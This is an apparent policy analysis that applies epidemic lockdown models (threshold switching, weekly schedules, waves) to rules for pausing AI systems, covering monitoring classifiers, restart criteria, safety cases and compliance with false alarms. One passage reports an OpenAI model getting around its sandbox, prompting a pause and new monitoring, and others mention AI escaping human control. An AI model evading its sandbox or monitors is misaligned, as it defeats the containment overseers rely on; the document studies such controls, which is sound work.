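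OpenAI monitors for signs of trouble that appear much earlier than incident reports. Its classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

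OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert makes some unnecessary pauses likely. Suppose there are 100 such alerts a year, 95 of them false, and staff can dismiss nine in ten of the false ones in time. OpenAI would then pause 14 or 15 times a year, and about two thirds of those pauses would be unnecessary. The limit could still be worthwhile, since each pause stops only one job.

### Switching on a schedule

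Bin and colleagues proposed a weekly schedule that ignores short-term data such as the latest case counts. After an initial long lockdown, society would open for one day and close for six each week. Late or incomplete data can't cause overshoot under this policy because the timing of switches doesn't depend on them. People and businesses also know in advance which days will be open.

The policy relies on an averaging theorem. If restrictions switch on and off quickly enough, the epidemic follows nearly the same path as it would under a constant infection rate equal to the average of the open and closed rates. As the cycle gets shorter, the difference between the two paths over any fixed period shrinks at least in proportion.

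Bin and colleagues used a reproduction number of 2.404 on open days and 0.42 on closed days. They reported an average of 0.734 for one open day and six closed days, but their formula, (2.404 + 6 × 0.42)/7, gives 0.7034, so the published figure probably lost a zero. Both numbers are well below 1, so infections die out.

The cycle has to be short because infections still grow on open days. With an infectious period of two weeks, infections would rise by about 11 percent on one open day and fall by 22 percent over the next six closed days. Five open days followed by 30 closed ones give the same share of days open, but infections would rise by 65 percent before each lockdown.

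Two open days a week bring the average to 0.99, which is barely low enough, while three bring it to 1.27. In the simulations, using a model fitted to data from Lombardy, infections never rose noticeably with two open days but peaked at 13 percent of the population with three.

Scheduled switching therefore prevents large waves without reducing the time spent in lockdown. With these reproduction numbers, any policy that holds infections steady must keep society closed 71 percent of the time. The one-day policy keeps it closed 86 percent of the time, and the extra closure drives infections down.

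Bin and colleagues added a slow adjustment to correct for mistakes. The authority starts from a full lockdown. At intervals of two weeks or more, it compares the latest change in infections with the change in the previous interval, allowing for the reporting delay. It adds an open day if the trend has clearly improved and removes one if it has clearly worsened. With a two-week interval, the simulated policy took about ten weeks to settle.

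This adjustment is itself a feedback rule with a threshold gap, so it can cycle too. If every schedule is either clearly too loose or clearly too strict, the authority may keep alternating between a loose one and a strict one. Bin and colleagues could choose the margins so that infections still fell on average.

A weekly schedule would make less sense for an AI system. In the running example, two days offline a week would halve the hazard every 60 weeks, while one day offline would let it double every 20 weeks. But these figures depend on developers repairing the system only while it is offline. In practice they can work on it all week, and users could save their riskiest tasks for the days it is online.

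Fixed waiting periods are a closer counterpart. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research doesn't depend on a measurement, so noisy data can't trigger or prolong it. Under a voluntary arrangement in a US government order, developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI*. The disadvantage of a fixed wait is that it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, and it may end before a dangerous model has been made safe.

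### Restarting on evidence of repair

A pause can instead end only when the developer shows that it has repaired the system. In the running example, this rule made pauses much rarer than ending them when reports stopped, and it nearly halved the average hazard, but nobody knows in advance how long such a pause will last.

OpenAI had used this kind of evidence to end an internal pause before its training pauses became public. It had stopped internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI then built new monitoring and tested it by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and announced this on 20 July, several weeks later,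 according to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

A replay of old failures is decent evidence that the monitoring catches those failures, but weak evidence that it would catch new ones. The number of cases also matters. If OpenAI had replayed 20 independent cases with no serious misses, the true rate of serious misses could still have been as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 cases, also without a serious miss.

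The repair also has to be in place wherever the model runs. OpenAI had switched these safeguards off to test the models' hacking abilities in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI had no published standard for deciding that the monitoring was good enough. The post reports a search, made with Claude's help, of company policies and AI safety research for numbers that would define when work may resume. Apart from five security levels for protecting model weights, from the research organisation RAND, all the numbers set in advance described how capable a model must be to require action. The search could have missed some, but the result fits the pauses of 2026, none of which ended because a published number had been met.

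Safety cases could fill this gap. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. On 28 September, during its second training pause, OpenAI called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, partly because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

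A staged return limits the damage if the evidence is wrong. The system in the earlier example causes eight serious incidents a month at full use, and half of them are reported. If it runs at 5 percent of full use for one month and 25 percent for another, it causes 2.4 incidents on average, compared with 16 in two months at full use. There is a 70 percent chance that at least one incident during the staged return is reported before full use resumes. The drawback is that customers have limited service for those two months.

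### Can waves be the better policy?

All of these designs treat cycling as something to avoid. Gros and Gros argued that waves may be less costly than they look.

Gros and Gros assumed that the economic cost of restrictions is proportional to how much they reduce the reproduction number. The reproduction number has to average 1 on any path that brings infections back to their starting level, as Galante and colleagues also found, so every such path has the same average cost, whether the authority alternates between lockdown and normal life or holds infections constant. They cite an estimate that stopping all transmission would cost about a quarter of GDP. With an R0 of 3, any path that ends where it began would therefore cost about 17 percent of GDP for as long as it lasts.

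If two policies have the same economic cost, the one with fewer infections is better. When infections swing between two thresholds, they spend more time below the midpoint than above it, because exponential growth starts slowly. With thresholds ten-fold apart, average infections are 29 percent lower than if the authority had held them at the midpoint, but 24 percent higher than the geometric mean of the thresholds (the square root of their product).

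The same arithmetic shows how moving the thresholds changes the average number infected.

| Lower and upper thresholds | Average number infected |
|---|---|
| 2,000 and 8,000 | 4,300 |
| Both moved by 1,000, to 1,000 and 9,000 | 3,600 |
| Both moved by a factor of two, to 1,000 and 16,000 | 5,400 |

Moving the thresholds apart by equal amounts reduces the average number infected, but moving them apart by equal factors increases it. Gros and Gros concluded that an authority that cares about the midpoint should make the gap as wide as hospital capacity allows.

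But their finding that holding infections steady costs the same at any level also weakens the case for waves. An authority that can hold infections at 5,000 could hold them at 2,000 for the same continuing cost. It would need stricter restrictions for a while to get there, but would then have fewer infections than under any of the cycles in the table. Gros and Gros acknowledged that neither of the policies they compared is optimal.

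The assumption about costs also matters. In some other models, confining half the population cuts transmission to a quarter, because both people in a meeting must be free to go out. The first restrictions then reduce transmission the most for their cost. With an R0 of 3, alternating between normal life and total lockdown would cost 58 percent more than holding infections steady. AI restrictions may well work the same way. Blocking a model's internet access could remove much of the danger at a modest cost, whereas shutting it down also stops all of its harmless uses.

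Neither version includes the cost of switching. A company that removes an AI system from its software and reinstalls it six times a year pays for the work each time, even if the total time offline is the same as for one long pause.

Waves do have an advantage if the danger varies over time. Gros and Gros showed that restrictions cost less if they are concentrated in the season when the virus spreads fastest. Suppose R0 is 1.5 in summer and 3 in winter. Letting infections grow in summer at a reproduction number of 1.3, then reducing it to 0.7 for an equally long winter, costs 10 percent less than holding it at 1 all year. The equivalent for AI would be concentrating restrictions in the weeks after a major release, if that is when the danger grows fastest.

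In *Riding the waves from epidemic to endemic*, Grass, Wrzaczek and colleagues (2024) looked for the best possible response in a model with viral mutations and changing immunity, rather than comparing a few policies. In some cases, the best response produced endless epidemic waves, even though infections would have settled at a stable level without intervention. So repeated waves don't prove that a government has made a mistake. But small changes in the model's parameters could make a completely different response optimal, so a government that didn't know the parameters precisely would have trouble telling whether it was in one of these cases.

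### When one incident could be irreversible

Both arguments for waves depend on society being able to bear repeated harm. That is a reasonable assumption for incidents that delay some flights or expose some customer records, but less clearly so for an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic or could permanently escape human control.

Waves can be safer than a steady policy even when the possible harm is irreversible. If the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to the hazard, only the total hazard over time matters, so waves with a lower average are safer. Waves that swing between a hazard of 1 and 10 are 29 percent less risky than a steady 5.5 if the risk is proportional to the hazard or to its square. They are more dangerous only if the risk rises much more steeply, such as with the fourth power of the hazard, which makes them 19 percent riskier.

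The result also changes if catastrophe becomes possible above some level. If that level is 8, the steady policy never reaches it, but the waves are above it 10 percent of the time. Gros and Gros similarly limited their conclusion to cases where hospitals can treat everyone. For AI, nobody has a measure comparable to the number of hospital beds that would show how much hazard society can absorb.

Small risks add up, which is a bigger problem for the case for perpetual waves. If each cycle carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance reaches about 10 percent after ten cycles and 40 percent after 50. Gros and Gros's cost result requires the epidemic to return to where it started, which can't happen after such an event. The same objection applies to any rule that lets a serious hazard continue indefinitely, including a steady policy with the same average risk.

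It applies especially to rules that wait for incidents. In the earlier example, where half of incidents were reported, the dangerous system caused about 22 incidents before a rule set at five reports a month paused it. If one incident in 100 were irreversible, there would be a 20 percent chance of catastrophe before the first pause.

Gros and Gros's argument still applies to harms that society can recover from, though mainly as a reason not to fear a wide threshold gap. For harms that society can't recover from, the authority has to act before the first incident, so it must rely on tests of what a model can do and on evidence about the model's safeguards.

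Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is an example of acting early. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. A company might accept that once or twice, but probably not every time a test gives an ambiguous result.

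### What false pauses do to compliance

People may stop cooperating with a rule that keeps raising false alarms, so the pause may not work when it is needed. This is an argument against accepting almost any number of unnecessary pauses, even to prevent a severe catastrophe.

Bin and colleagues expected the emotional strain of the first lockdowns to make high compliance much harder to achieve again. Their simulations also show that a policy fails if compliance falls too far. A schedule of two open days and 12 closed ones controlled the epidemic when closed days had no more than about a third of normal transmission, but failed at three eighths. It also worked with up to 80 percent more mixing than usual on open days, but failed when mixing doubled. The slow adjustment corrected both failures by closing society for more of the time, which might reduce compliance further.

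People can avoid an AI pause in less visible ways. Customers may move to another system, staff may dismiss alerts too quickly, and developers may stop looking for incidents. OpenAI's internal monitoring has already caused unnecessary interruptions. The company made the first version deliberately cautious, then kept adjusting it to interrupt harmless work less often without weakening the safeguards.

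A less sensitive rule can be better even if preventing catastrophe is all that matters. Suppose a system averages two incidents a month for a year, then becomes dangerous and averages eight, with every incident reported. A rule that pauses the system after three reports in a month would have a 99 percent chance of pausing it in the first dangerous month, compared with 90 percent for a rule that requires five. But the three-report rule would also cause about four false pauses during the safe year, compared with fewer than one under the five-report rule.

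If each false pause permanently reduces the remaining compliance by a tenth, the more sensitive rule would stop only about 66 percent of the dangerous use after that first month, compared with about 84 percent for the less sensitive rule. The two rules do equally well if the loss per false pause is about 3 percent, and the less sensitive rule does better if it is larger.

The 10 percent loss is an assumption, and the real figure probably depends on how disruptive the pauses are. A false alarm that stops one training job for an hour should do much less damage than one that takes a product away from every customer. An authority could therefore use a sensitive trigger for brief, narrow restrictions and require stronger evidence before a full shutdown.
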